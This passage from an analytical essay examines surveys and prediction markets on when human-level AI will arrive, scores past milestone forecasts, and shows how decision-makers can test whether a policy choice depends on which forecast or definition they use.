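For the narrower milestones, the answer format alone can change the forecasts. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year earlier. The paper gives a standard error of 0.18 years, but its reported standard deviation of 2.0 years across 32 tasks implies about 0.35. Chance is an unlikely explanation even with the larger figure. Yet of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had moved later. This is partly because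 AI Impacts kept asking about every task from 2016, including any that machines could already do, and both answer formats accept only future dates. Even if someone correctly predicted in 2016 that a machine would win at poker by 2019, the next round would still record a later date for poker.

### Whether the respondents stayed comparable

AI Impacts added four venues to its survey in 2023. If authors at those venues had expected HLMI sooner than authors at the original two, the forecast date would have moved earlier without anybody changing their mind. Grace and colleagues found that the two groups had similar opinions, so the added venues probably explain little of the 13-year shift.

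The likely shortage of researchers from frontier AI companies is harder to correct for, because people who no longer publish at the six venues are not invited. Its effect would cancel out between rounds unless the shortage grew. For a rough estimate with invented numbers, suppose that these researchers made up 10% of one round's respondents and 5% of the next, and that they gave HLMI an 80% chance by 2042 while everyone else gave it 45%. The average would drop from 48.5% to just under 47% even if nobody changed their mind. Near its middle, the 2023 curve rises by about two percentage points a year, so the published date would be about a year too late. If frontier researchers do expect HLMI earlier and their shortage has grown, the measured shift is slightly too small.

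Asking the same people again avoids this problem. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from the 2016 ESPAI, got 84 replies, and could match 49 of them to an earlier HLMI forecast. The group's HLMI forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant. People with an undergraduate degree from Asia were underrepresented, making up 14% of those who replied and 29% of those who didn't. They tend to expect HLMI sooner, so their lower response rate affects the panel's dates more than it affects the change between surveys, unless their opinions moved differently from everyone else's.

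Before reading "not significant" as "no change", one should ask how large a change 49 people could reveal. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of answer formats gives an idea of how much individuals differ. Their standard error of 0.195 on a logarithmic scale, with 289 people in two roughly equal groups, implies a standard deviation of about

$$\sigma\approx\frac{0.195\times\sqrt{289}}{2}\approx1.66$$

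so answers typically differ from one another by a factor of five or so. Assume that each person's answers in 2016 and 2019 have a correlation of 0.5. The changes then have a standard deviation of 1.66 too, and the average change among 49 people has a standard error of $1.66/7\approx0.24$. For an 80% chance of reaching significance at the usual 5% level, the true change has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

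$$e^{2.8\times0.24}\approx1.9$$

In 2019, the year 2062 was 43 years away. The panel would have reliably detected a change only if that wait had roughly halved, moving the date to about 2041, or roughly doubled, moving it to about 2102. If people's two answers agreed much more closely, with a correlation of 0.8, the limits would be about 2047 and 2084, and 2076 would still lie between them. Under the weaker correlation, the panel would have missed a change as large as ESPAI's in 2023 more often than not. The panel therefore rules out a rough halving or doubling of the wait, but not a shift of ten or fifteen years in either direction.

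### Why Metaculus can move the other way

Metaculus lets forecasters revise their answers at any time, so its dates change faster than those from the AI Impacts survey, which is repeated after a year or more. Grace and colleagues report that a Metaculus median for general AI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, in line with the surveys. But the Metaculus median for "weakly general AI" can move later while researchers' dates for HLMI move earlier, and the two changes need not conflict.

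A near forecast date moves later as time passes without the event happening, even if the forecaster's opinion of AI doesn't change. Suppose that a forecaster sees a 30% chance each year that some system will pass all the tests. The chance that none has passed after two years is $0.7^2=49\%$, so her median is about two years away. If a year goes by without a success and she learns nothing else, her median is still about two years away, which is a year later on the calendar. A survey date would drift in the same way if nothing else happened, so ESPAI's dates moved earlier despite this drift.

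The Metaculus question also requires somebody to run the tests and announce the result, whereas ESPAI's respondents judge only what is feasible. Forecasters who notice that nobody is holding the right kind of Turing test should give a later date, even if they think the latest models would pass it. Metaculus forecasters also change from month to month, so a shift in the median can come from newcomers.

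### How the 2016 milestones turned out

A shift in opinion doesn't show whether the new opinion is more accurate than the old one. It is too early to check this with the HLMI forecasts, but ESPAI's respondents also forecast when AI would be able to do narrower tasks, and some of the dates they gave have passed.

Zhang and colleagues counted the milestones met by January 2022. The 2016 forecasts implied about 3.9 (95% range 1 to 7), and the researchers counted two. The 2019 forecasts implied about 1.7, and they counted one. Both sets of forecasts were slightly too optimistic, by amounts that chance could easily produce. But the two milestones met from the 2016 survey came earlier than respondents had expected. Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top poker players in July 2019, about two years before the 50% date from 2016. DeepMind's Agent57 beat a human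 benchmark on Atari games in March 2020, more than 13 years before the 50% date of late 2033.

Levermore (2023) examined 32 milestones from the 2016 survey in February 2023. He used the median answers in the fixed-probabilities format and judged that 10 tasks had become feasible, against about nine that the experts had expected. To measure how well the forecasts distinguished between tasks, he calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

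$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner. Levermore concludes that the experts did a fairly good job and that people should trust their unresolved forecasts slightly more.

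His own table supports a more modest conclusion. Respondents had each given only three points, so he rounded most probabilities down to the nearest of those points.

| Probability after rounding | Tasks | Judged feasible by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The experts expected about nine successes in 32 tasks, or 29%. Giving every task a 29% chance would have scored 0.215, practically the same as the experts' forecasts. The experts were right about the overall pace, but their views on which tasks would come first did little to improve their score. Levermore also shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks and got 0.31, but that was a single shuffle. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, and roughly one in ten would do at least as well as the real forecasts. He points out that his rounding makes the experts look worse,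 so a finer analysis might show more skill. In his judgment, AI had advanced faster than they expected in text and coding and more slowly in games and robotics.

### Disputes over what counts as meeting a milestone

Zhang and colleagues count the Atari milestone as met in 2020, but Levermore counts it as still unmet in 2023. The milestone requires an AI to beat professional game testers on *all* Atari games, and Agent57 beat a benchmark, so both readings are defensible. The experts' median forecast gave the milestone little chance of being met so early, so counting it as met would worsen their Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.24.

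It is also unclear whether other milestones have been met. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepMind's AlphaStar had reached the top 0.15% of StarCraft players on the European server but had not beaten the best players. They also thought that language models might already be able to write a good history essay or answer factual questions better than a person, but nobody had tested them on exactly those tasks. A checker who requires a published demonstration will count a milestone as missed if nobody has demonstrated it, even if AI systems could already meet it.

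One milestone was for an AI to explain its choice of moves in a game. A reader commenting on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a forum copy of Levermore's analysis, argued that it had been met. The reader cited a Meta system that negotiated with people in the game Diplomacy, and a chess game in which ChatGPT explained all its moves until it began to make impossible ones. Levermore's table counts the milestone as met. He was stricter about GPT-4, which OpenAI had apparently finished by February 2023 but released only in March. In another copy of the discussion, he declined to count its abilities because his criteria required public disclosure. He thought the true number of milestones met could be anywhere from 7 to 15, a range wide enough that the experts could have been too optimistic or far too cautious.

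### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked with less dispute. In late 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress by the end of 2025, and the research institute Epoch AI later reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the 421 participants came through social media and a newsletter. They were a very different group from ESPAI's respondents, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030.

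| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
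| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly good, though the one for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some participants had an easier task because they responded later. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that OpenAI announced its o3 model during that time. Late respondents could see that the best FrontierMath score had jumped from 2% to 24%, which was more than halfway to the eventual result.

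The forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were worse. Revenue was almost twice the median forecast. The starting figure was partly out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even an updated figure would have given only $19.2 billion after threefold growth, the top of many participants' range. OpenAI raised its rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", which participants had given a 30% chance. Their median forecast for the share of Americans who would call technology the country's main problem was about three times too high. A question about OpenAI's rating for persuasion could not be resolved because the company dropped the category.

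In *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports LEAP forecasts of the longest software tasks that AI will complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, so they can soon be scored. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from 1.5 hours when the survey wave opened. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results on 8 May, three days before the wave closed. To score the forecasts fairly, researchers will therefore have to separate answers given before that date from those given after it.

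### What near forecasts say about distant ones

Accuracy over one to six years would be good evidence about HLMI if people with better near-term forecasts also had distinctive views on HLMI, but there is little sign that they do. In the 2025 forecasts, participants who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's milestone forecasts and their HLMI forecasts in 2019, though they could have missed a weak one because each person forecast only three milestones. A reader who knew which researchers predicted milestones best would still not know whether to trust an early or a late date for HLMI.

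Forecasters can also agree about benchmark results but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who differ mainly on how far benchmark gains count as progress towards HLMI. One expects HLMI around the early 2030s, and the other has argued that it is several decades away. High scores in 2025 can't show which of them is right, whereas the underestimate of revenue at least concerns AI's usefulness.

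We won't learn much from the early part of an HLMI forecast either. In 2023, ESPAI's respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. If 2027 ends without it, they will have given that outcome a 90% chance, and a skeptic who gave HLMI 2% will have given the same outcome 98%. The skeptic's probability is only 1.09 times as high, which is hardly a reason to prefer the skeptic's forecast.

### Which answer format is more accurate

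None of these checks shows whether people forecast better when they give years or percentages. Levermore scored only the fixed-probabilities answers, because the shortest period in the 2016 fixed-years format, ten years, had not yet passed. For poker, the median fixed-probabilities answer of three years was almost exactly right, while Zhang and colleagues' date from both formats combined was two years late. But the fixed-probabilities answers for StarCraft, Angry Birds and folding laundry were five and a half years or less, and Levermore judged all three still unmet after five and a half years. A format that produces earlier dates will look more accurate on tasks that machines master quickly and less accurate on the rest.

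The ten-year period ended in June 2026, so researchers can now score both formats on the same tasks. For an AI song in the US Top 40, the median respondent gave a 50% date ten years away in one format and a 27.5% chance within ten years in the other. If no such song had charted by then, the squared errors are

$$0.5^2=0.25\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.275^2\approx0.08$$

and the fixed-years answer wins. If one had, its error is $0.725^2\approx0.53$ and it loses. Adding up the errors over all the tasks would give the first direct comparison, but the result would depend partly on whether AI advanced faster or slower in that decade than researchers expected. Levermore sampled ten of the tasks and found that the fixed-years format gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two. Wherever the formats differ, the one with the earlier forecast does better if the task came early,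 whether or not it helps people think more clearly. To separate better judgment from a lucky guess about the pace of progress, researchers would have to repeat the comparison over several periods, or check whether one format better distinguishes the tasks that came early from those that came late.

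## Testing whether a decision depends on the differences

Past forecasts can't show which of two distant dates to trust, but someone making a decision may not need to know. If they would do the same thing whether the chance of an event is 12% or 35%, they can leave the disagreement unresolved.

To test whether a decision depends on the definition, survey users can state the decision, choose the event that would make it right or wrong, and work out how probable that event must be for their choice to change. They can then look up the survey results under every definition that could reasonably stand for the event. If the results are all above that probability, or all below it, the decision doesn't depend on the definition.

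### Choosing the event

A labor ministry and an AI safety institute may both ask when AGI will arrive, but they need different answers. The ministry cares about people losing or changing jobs, which happens only when employers adopt machines. HLMI and FAOL could both be feasible while everybody still worked. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research for governments, notes how much the delay between feasibility and adoption varies. Coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match human diagnostic performance in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, clinical integration and training.

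A question about use suits the ministry better than one about feasibility. LEAP has asked one, and Portfolio reports that experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median was 10%. The match is still imperfect because people are paid for assisted hours, so the ministry would also want forecasts of employment.

The safety institute has to be ready by the time AI can do serious damage, and AI could do that without being able to wire a house. Bengio and colleagues include four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization. In the scenario with the fastest progress, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and pursues broad strategic goals on its own, but still lags behind them in most physical tasks. Neither HLMI nor FAOL would have arrived in that world, so an institute that waited for either would be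 too late. Some precautions are needed even earlier, such as better security for a dangerous model, which is of little use once somebody has stolen the model.

Many safety plans focus on the automation of AI research, because AI that improves AI could speed up everything else. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that people should take seriously even the possibility of full automation within a few years. It cites Anthropic's estimate that the share of its research and development work done by AI with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

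ESPAI includes a question about the job of an AI researcher, which is close to this event. According to 80,000 Hours, the median respondent in 2023 gave machines a 5% chance of being able to do that job by 2033 and 10% by 2043. The median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL, so the choice of question matters a great deal here. But even the AI researcher question uses too strict a criterion, because, as 80,000 Hours points out, an AI that greatly speeds up research will probably arrive before one that can replace a researcher entirely.

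Often no survey has asked about exactly the right event. A stricter or looser question can still help, because it sets a minimum or a maximum.

| Decision | Event that matters | Closest question | What the answer gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for AI that can do serious harm | Dangerous capability | ESPAI, HLMI | A minimum, since machines that can do every task can do the dangerous ones |
| Prepare for an economy without human workers | Machines have replaced everyone | ESPAI, FAOL | A maximum, since nobody can adopt machines that people can't yet build |
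| Help the first tenth of workers to lose their jobs | Partial adoption | ESPAI, HLMI or FAOL | Neither |
| Plan the American power supply | AI's share of electricity use | Forecasting Research Institute, share in 2030 | The quantity itself |

If a minimum probability is above the level at which the choice changes, that is enough reason to act. If it is below, the actual probability could still be on either side of that level, so a late date for HLMI can't show that a safety institute has plenty of time. A maximum probability can justify waiting if it is below that level, but it can't justify acting.

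Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety measures on what AI can do and workforce measures on observed labor market effects, such as lost jobs. The workforce recommendation suits unemployment benefits, which a government can extend within months, but it suits education less well. A child who starts school in 2026 will still be working in the 2070s, and many choices about education will be made before job losses are visible.

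### The probability at which the choice changes

Suppose that a measure costs $C$ and saves $B$ if the event happens. If the event has probability $p$, the measure is worth taking when $pB$ is greater than $C$, so the choice changes at

$$p^*=\frac{C}{B}$$

In the example below, a government is preparing for machines that could do all human work. It wants its rules in place before firms start to use such machines, so the right event to forecast is when the machines become feasible. The amounts are invented.

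| Measure | Cost | Saving if the event happens within 20 years | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public inquiry | €5 million | €500 million | 1% |
| Permanent agency | €500 million | €5 billion | 10% |
| Early tax reform | €10 billion | €40 billion | 25% |

$B$ is the amount the measure saves, which may be much less than the total damage. Surveys rarely ask how much a measure would save. Sarma and colleagues give this as one reason decision-makers make little use of forecasts, since they can't learn from a 20% chance of an event whether a particular action would make it less likely.

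The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues is more helpful, because its experts estimated each risk with and without additional measures. For a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030, the measures cut the average estimate from 21.5% to 12%. If such a catastrophe cost exactly $100 billion, the lowest financial loss that the study counts, the reduction would be worth

$$(0.215-0.12)\times\$100\text{ billion}=\$9.5\text{ billion}$$

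Any package of measures that achieved this for less would pay for itself on this risk alone. The calculation leaves out the other kinds of harm in the study, including deaths, so it probably understates the benefit. It also assumes the experts' estimates are accurate.

Some organizations set a threshold in advance. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a trade press report on the Delphi study, notes that many risk frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and would normally require action. The experts put 18 of the 24 risks above that level, and five would stay above it even with cost-effective measures. A regulator with such a rule should first check how its framework defines a catastrophe. If the rule was meant for accidents that kill many people, it may not fit a study that can count a purely financial loss as a catastrophe.

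People who accept the same forecast can still choose differently, because they weigh advantages and disadvantages differently. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist, who may disagree about how much innovation to give up for security. ESPAI's respondents also disagreed in 2024 about which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

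### The test with ESPAI's answers

For the 2024 round, Portfolio gives the dates by which HLMI and FAOL each have a 50% chance of occurring, but not the probability of either within 20 years. Adamczewski tabulates the 20-year probabilities for the 2023 round, among respondents who used the fixed-years format.

| Threshold | HLMI, mean 34.7% | HLMI, median 30% | FAOL, mean 12.3% | FAOL, median 2% |
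|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Act | Act | Act | Act |
| 10% | Act | Act | Act | Don't act |
| 25% | Act | Act | Don't act | Don't act |
| 40% | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |

The government can set up its inquiry without deciding what a "task" is, because all four figures are above 1%. However, the FAOL median is only just above 1%, and at least 15% of FAOL respondents answered 0%.

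At the agency's 10% threshold, the two means lead to the same decision, but the two medians don't. Half of the FAOL answers are 2% or less, and at least 15% are 30% or more. The median shows how a majority vote would go if each respondent applied the 10% threshold to their own forecast, while the mean gives every forecast equal weight.

An analogy from 80,000 Hours helps in choosing between the mean and the median. If 30% of experts say that your plane will explode and 70% say that it won't, you should act as if there were a significant risk. If everyone in both groups is certain, the mean risk is 30% and the median is 0%, but few people would board just because the median is 0%. When a minority of experts expects something very harmful, the mean is usually the better guide, which favors setting up the agency.

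The case for the agency isn't secure, however. About 387 people gave these FAOL answers, and with a mean of 12.3% the standard error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.123\times0.877}{387}}\approx0.017$$

or 1.7 percentage points. Another sample of the same researchers could have produced a mean slightly below 10%.

The decision on the tax reform depends on the definition, because both HLMI figures are above 25% and both FAOL figures are below it. Switching between the mean and the median doesn't change that. Pooling the two questions wouldn't settle whether the government should believe the answers about tasks or the answers about occupations. If the government can't decide, it could pay for a detailed plan now and agree on what would make it reconsider.

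Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers of this kind, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Triggers also need clear criteria. Anthropic's 26% comes from one company, and "substantially automated" might cover more or less work than Anthropic's measure does, so the figure doesn't show that the world is halfway to the second trigger.

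The test should include results from different answer formats as well as different definitions, because the format can also change the decision. At a threshold of 40%, all four figures are too low to justify a measure, so the choice of definition doesn't seem to matter. But in the fixed-probabilities format, the median respondent put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, and by that figure the measure would be worth taking.

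A safety institute can read the table differently, because the HLMI and FAOL answers each give a minimum for the chance of dangerous capability, and the institute can use the higher one. If its threshold is 25%, it should act on the HLMI answers, even though the FAOL answers are below the threshold. This assumes respondents had two different events in mind. If they were making up numbers in response to the wording, the higher minimum is no more reliable than the lower one.

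### Why a rough answer can be enough

In an Our World in Data article excerpted in Aldred's *[Our World in Data] AI timelines* (2023), the economist Max Roser finds agreement among forecasts that give different dates. He draws on the forecasts of 812 individual AI experts, the combined estimate of 315 Metaculus forecasters and a detailed study by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He sees no consensus on when human-level AI will arrive, but notes that many experts expect it in less than a century. He writes that most people who study the question give transformative AI at least an even chance within 50 years. He concludes that public debate and major institutions give far too little attention to the possibility.

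Whether the claim about 50 years holds depends on the definition. On average, ESPAI's 2023 respondents gave HLMI a better than even chance within 40 years but gave FAOL only about 25% within 50. But Roser's practical conclusion holds even if the chance is well below 50%. A 25% chance that machines could do every job within 50 years would be reason enough for a finance ministry to discuss the possibility.

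Katja Grace argues more modestly in the AI Impacts FAQ that the survey disproves the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about it destroying humanity. That claim would reassure the public if it were true. Respondents don't need to be good at forecasting to disprove it, because it is about what researchers believe. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* reports that Grace also told *New Scientist* that researchers' general belief in a risk that isn't tiny is more informative than the exact percentage.

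Her evidence removes one reason for thinking that AI is safe, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous. She uses it mainly to call for serious investigation, which costs so little compared with the possible harm that even a very low probability of that harm would justify it. The exact percentage does matter for expensive measures. Even the claim that the risk isn't tiny assumes that people who write 5% mean roughly that, and the experiment with "1 in X" answers casts some doubt on this assumption.

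Grace also argues that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that rushes a technology is betting that the benefits outweigh the harms, and one that regulates it strictly is making a different bet. She thinks that when there is no trustworthy model, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. This is a persuasive reason to consult surveys, but it doesn't establish how much weight they deserve. Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates, and would often prefer urgent, more careful analysis to action based on the exact numbers.

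80,000 Hours compares five groups by the year in which each saw a 25% chance of AGI.

| Group | Date of forecast | 25% chance by | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | January 2025 | 2026 | Unclear |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | About 2032 | HLMI |
| Metaculus forecasters | January 2025 | 2027 | Metaculus's list of tests |
| Superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 2022 | 2047 | The same tests |
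| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 2023 | About 2029 | The same tests |

The last three groups used one definition, and their dates still span 20 years. Part of that spread is because the earliest forecasts were made before ChatGPT. Metaculus's date has also moved later since then, and was 2029 in February 2026.

Someone who would act only if the chance of AGI by 2030 were at least 25% would act if they relied on the forecasts of three of the groups, but wait if they relied on those of the other two. At a lower threshold, more of the forecasts might lead to the same choice. 80,000 Hours concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility that expert opinion can neither rule in nor rule out. That conclusion is useful to people whose preparations are worthwhile even if AGI by then is only a realistic possibility, but it gives little help when a decision depends on whether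 the chance is 15% or 35%.

### Forecasting skill, unstable answers and shared error

80,000 Hours doubts the researchers' exact numbers, partly because a specialist in one type of algorithm can publish at a leading conference without being good at judging trends across the field. This objection is fair, but trained forecasters don't reliably give later dates. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that in the spring 2026 wave of LEAP, the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance that AI would reliably complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028. The median expert's date was 2030, and the public's was 2037. A software company planning for 2030 with a 50% threshold would therefore make the same decision using the experts' or the superforecasters' forecasts, but a different one using the public's.

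Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting near-term political and economic events, and that skill may not carry over to unprecedented events decades away. According to 80,000 Hours, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament wrongly predicted the growth of computing power for AI training. A decision-maker can reasonably consult both groups. Their disagreement matters more when their forecasts fall on opposite sides of a threshold that would change the decision than when they differ by a few years.

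A deeper objection is that the answers may not reflect actual beliefs. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, describes the 2023 round as "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". If people make up a number when they see the question, averaging a thousand such answers won't produce knowledge.

The answers follow the content of the questions to some extent. In the fixed-years format, respondents who answered about individual jobs and then about FAOL gave a median chance of 50% that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, 10% for an AI researcher's job and 2% for all occupations. The figure for all occupations should be the lowest, since machines that can do every job can also do these two. Respondents therefore seem to distinguish between easier and harder events when they see them together, but they could still be wrong about every date.

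The threshold test also works even if the answers are unstable. It treats the different answers as a range of what the same population will say, and checks whether the whole range leads to the same choice. But the range covers only the wordings that somebody has tried. Before 2016, a reader with only Müller and Bostrom's question would not have known that asking about "all occupations" could add decades to the forecast.

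The hardest objection to answer is that surveys may agree because they share the same error. Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. They call these methods independent, which is too generous. People in all these groups saw ChatGPT, read many of the same papers and can look up one another's forecasts. Suppose that five groups make errors of equal size, and that the errors of any two groups have a correlation of 0.5. Their average is then only as informative as

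$$\frac{5}{1+4\times0.5}\approx1.7$$

independent groups. The 0.5 is invented, and nobody can measure the real correlation for HLMI until the outcome is known.

Some evidence suggests that the errors aren't all shared. According to 80,000 Hours, company leaders have historically been too optimistic about AI progress and published researchers too pessimistic. But this concerns near-term progress, and both groups could still be wrong in the same direction about the last steps to HLMI.

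A decision-maker can at least calculate how large a shared error would have to be to change the choice. With a threshold of 1%, the FAOL mean of 12.3% could be 12 times too high and the inquiry would still be worthwhile. With a threshold of 10%, the agency would fail the test if the same figure were only about 1.2 times too high. The HLMI mean could be about 1.4 times too high before it stopped supporting the tax reform. I'd be comfortable with only the first of these margins.

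### How the International AI Safety Report presents forecasts

Bengio and colleagues write for governments that face what they call an evidence dilemma. Acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. Their chapter on AI capabilities by 2030 forecasts several specific events and separates what AI can do from how widely people use it. These forecasts are a much better start than a single date for AGI, but they differ a good deal in how well they suit a given decision.

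The electricity question covers a quantity that someone planning power stations needs. The median forecast from experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute was that training and running AI would use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030. But the median doesn't show how likely a much higher figure is, which a planner also needs to know because a shortage costs more than some spare capacity.

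A forecast about mathematics has clear criteria, but no decision obviously depends on it. Experts in the same survey gave a 50% chance that AI would correctly answer 55% of undergraduate-level problems in the FrontierMath benchmark by 2027, and 75% by 2030. It is hard to think of a law that a parliament should pass if AI scores 55% but not if it scores 45%. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model with 90% accuracy on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build working software.

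The most useful forecast for a safety institute comes from a pilot study on whether AI progress could speed up enough to fit six years of advances, like those from 2018 to 2024, into two. The median probability was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. An institute that prepares for anything with at least a 5% probability would prepare whichever figure it used. If its threshold is 10%, it has to decide which group to trust, and a better definition of the event wouldn't help it decide.

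Bengio and colleagues add that forecasters raised their estimates to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on projects that take a month. They don't say which forecasters, but they must mean the superforecasters, because the experts had started at 20%. For the institute with the 10% threshold, this conditional estimate is more useful than the headline figures. If it trusts the superforecasters, it can wait for now and prepare as soon as AI outperforms people on month-long research. However, the chapter places the speed-up only "in the next few years", with no end date, and doesn't explain how anyone would measure six years of advances.

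In the four OECD scenarios, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible but don't give probabilities for them. A government can still check a plan against each scenario. If the plan is worth its cost in all four, the government doesn't need the probabilities to decide on it. Sarma and colleagues defend this way of planning with examples from national security, where officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001 without first agreeing on how likely these events are.

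The comparison works for plans that cost little relative to the harm they could prevent, because their thresholds are far below any probability that experts are likely to give. It doesn't work for a plan that is worthwhile only if progress accelerates and costs a great deal if it doesn't. To decide on such a plan, a minister needs to know whether the chance of acceleration is nearer 5% or 30%, and the word "plausible" could describe either.

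Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, so they could hardly have set thresholds for their readers. But their scenarios are detailed enough to ask about in a survey, so they could have listed several groups' probabilities next to each scenario, with the exact question each group answered. Governments could then have compared those probabilities with the costs of their own plans.
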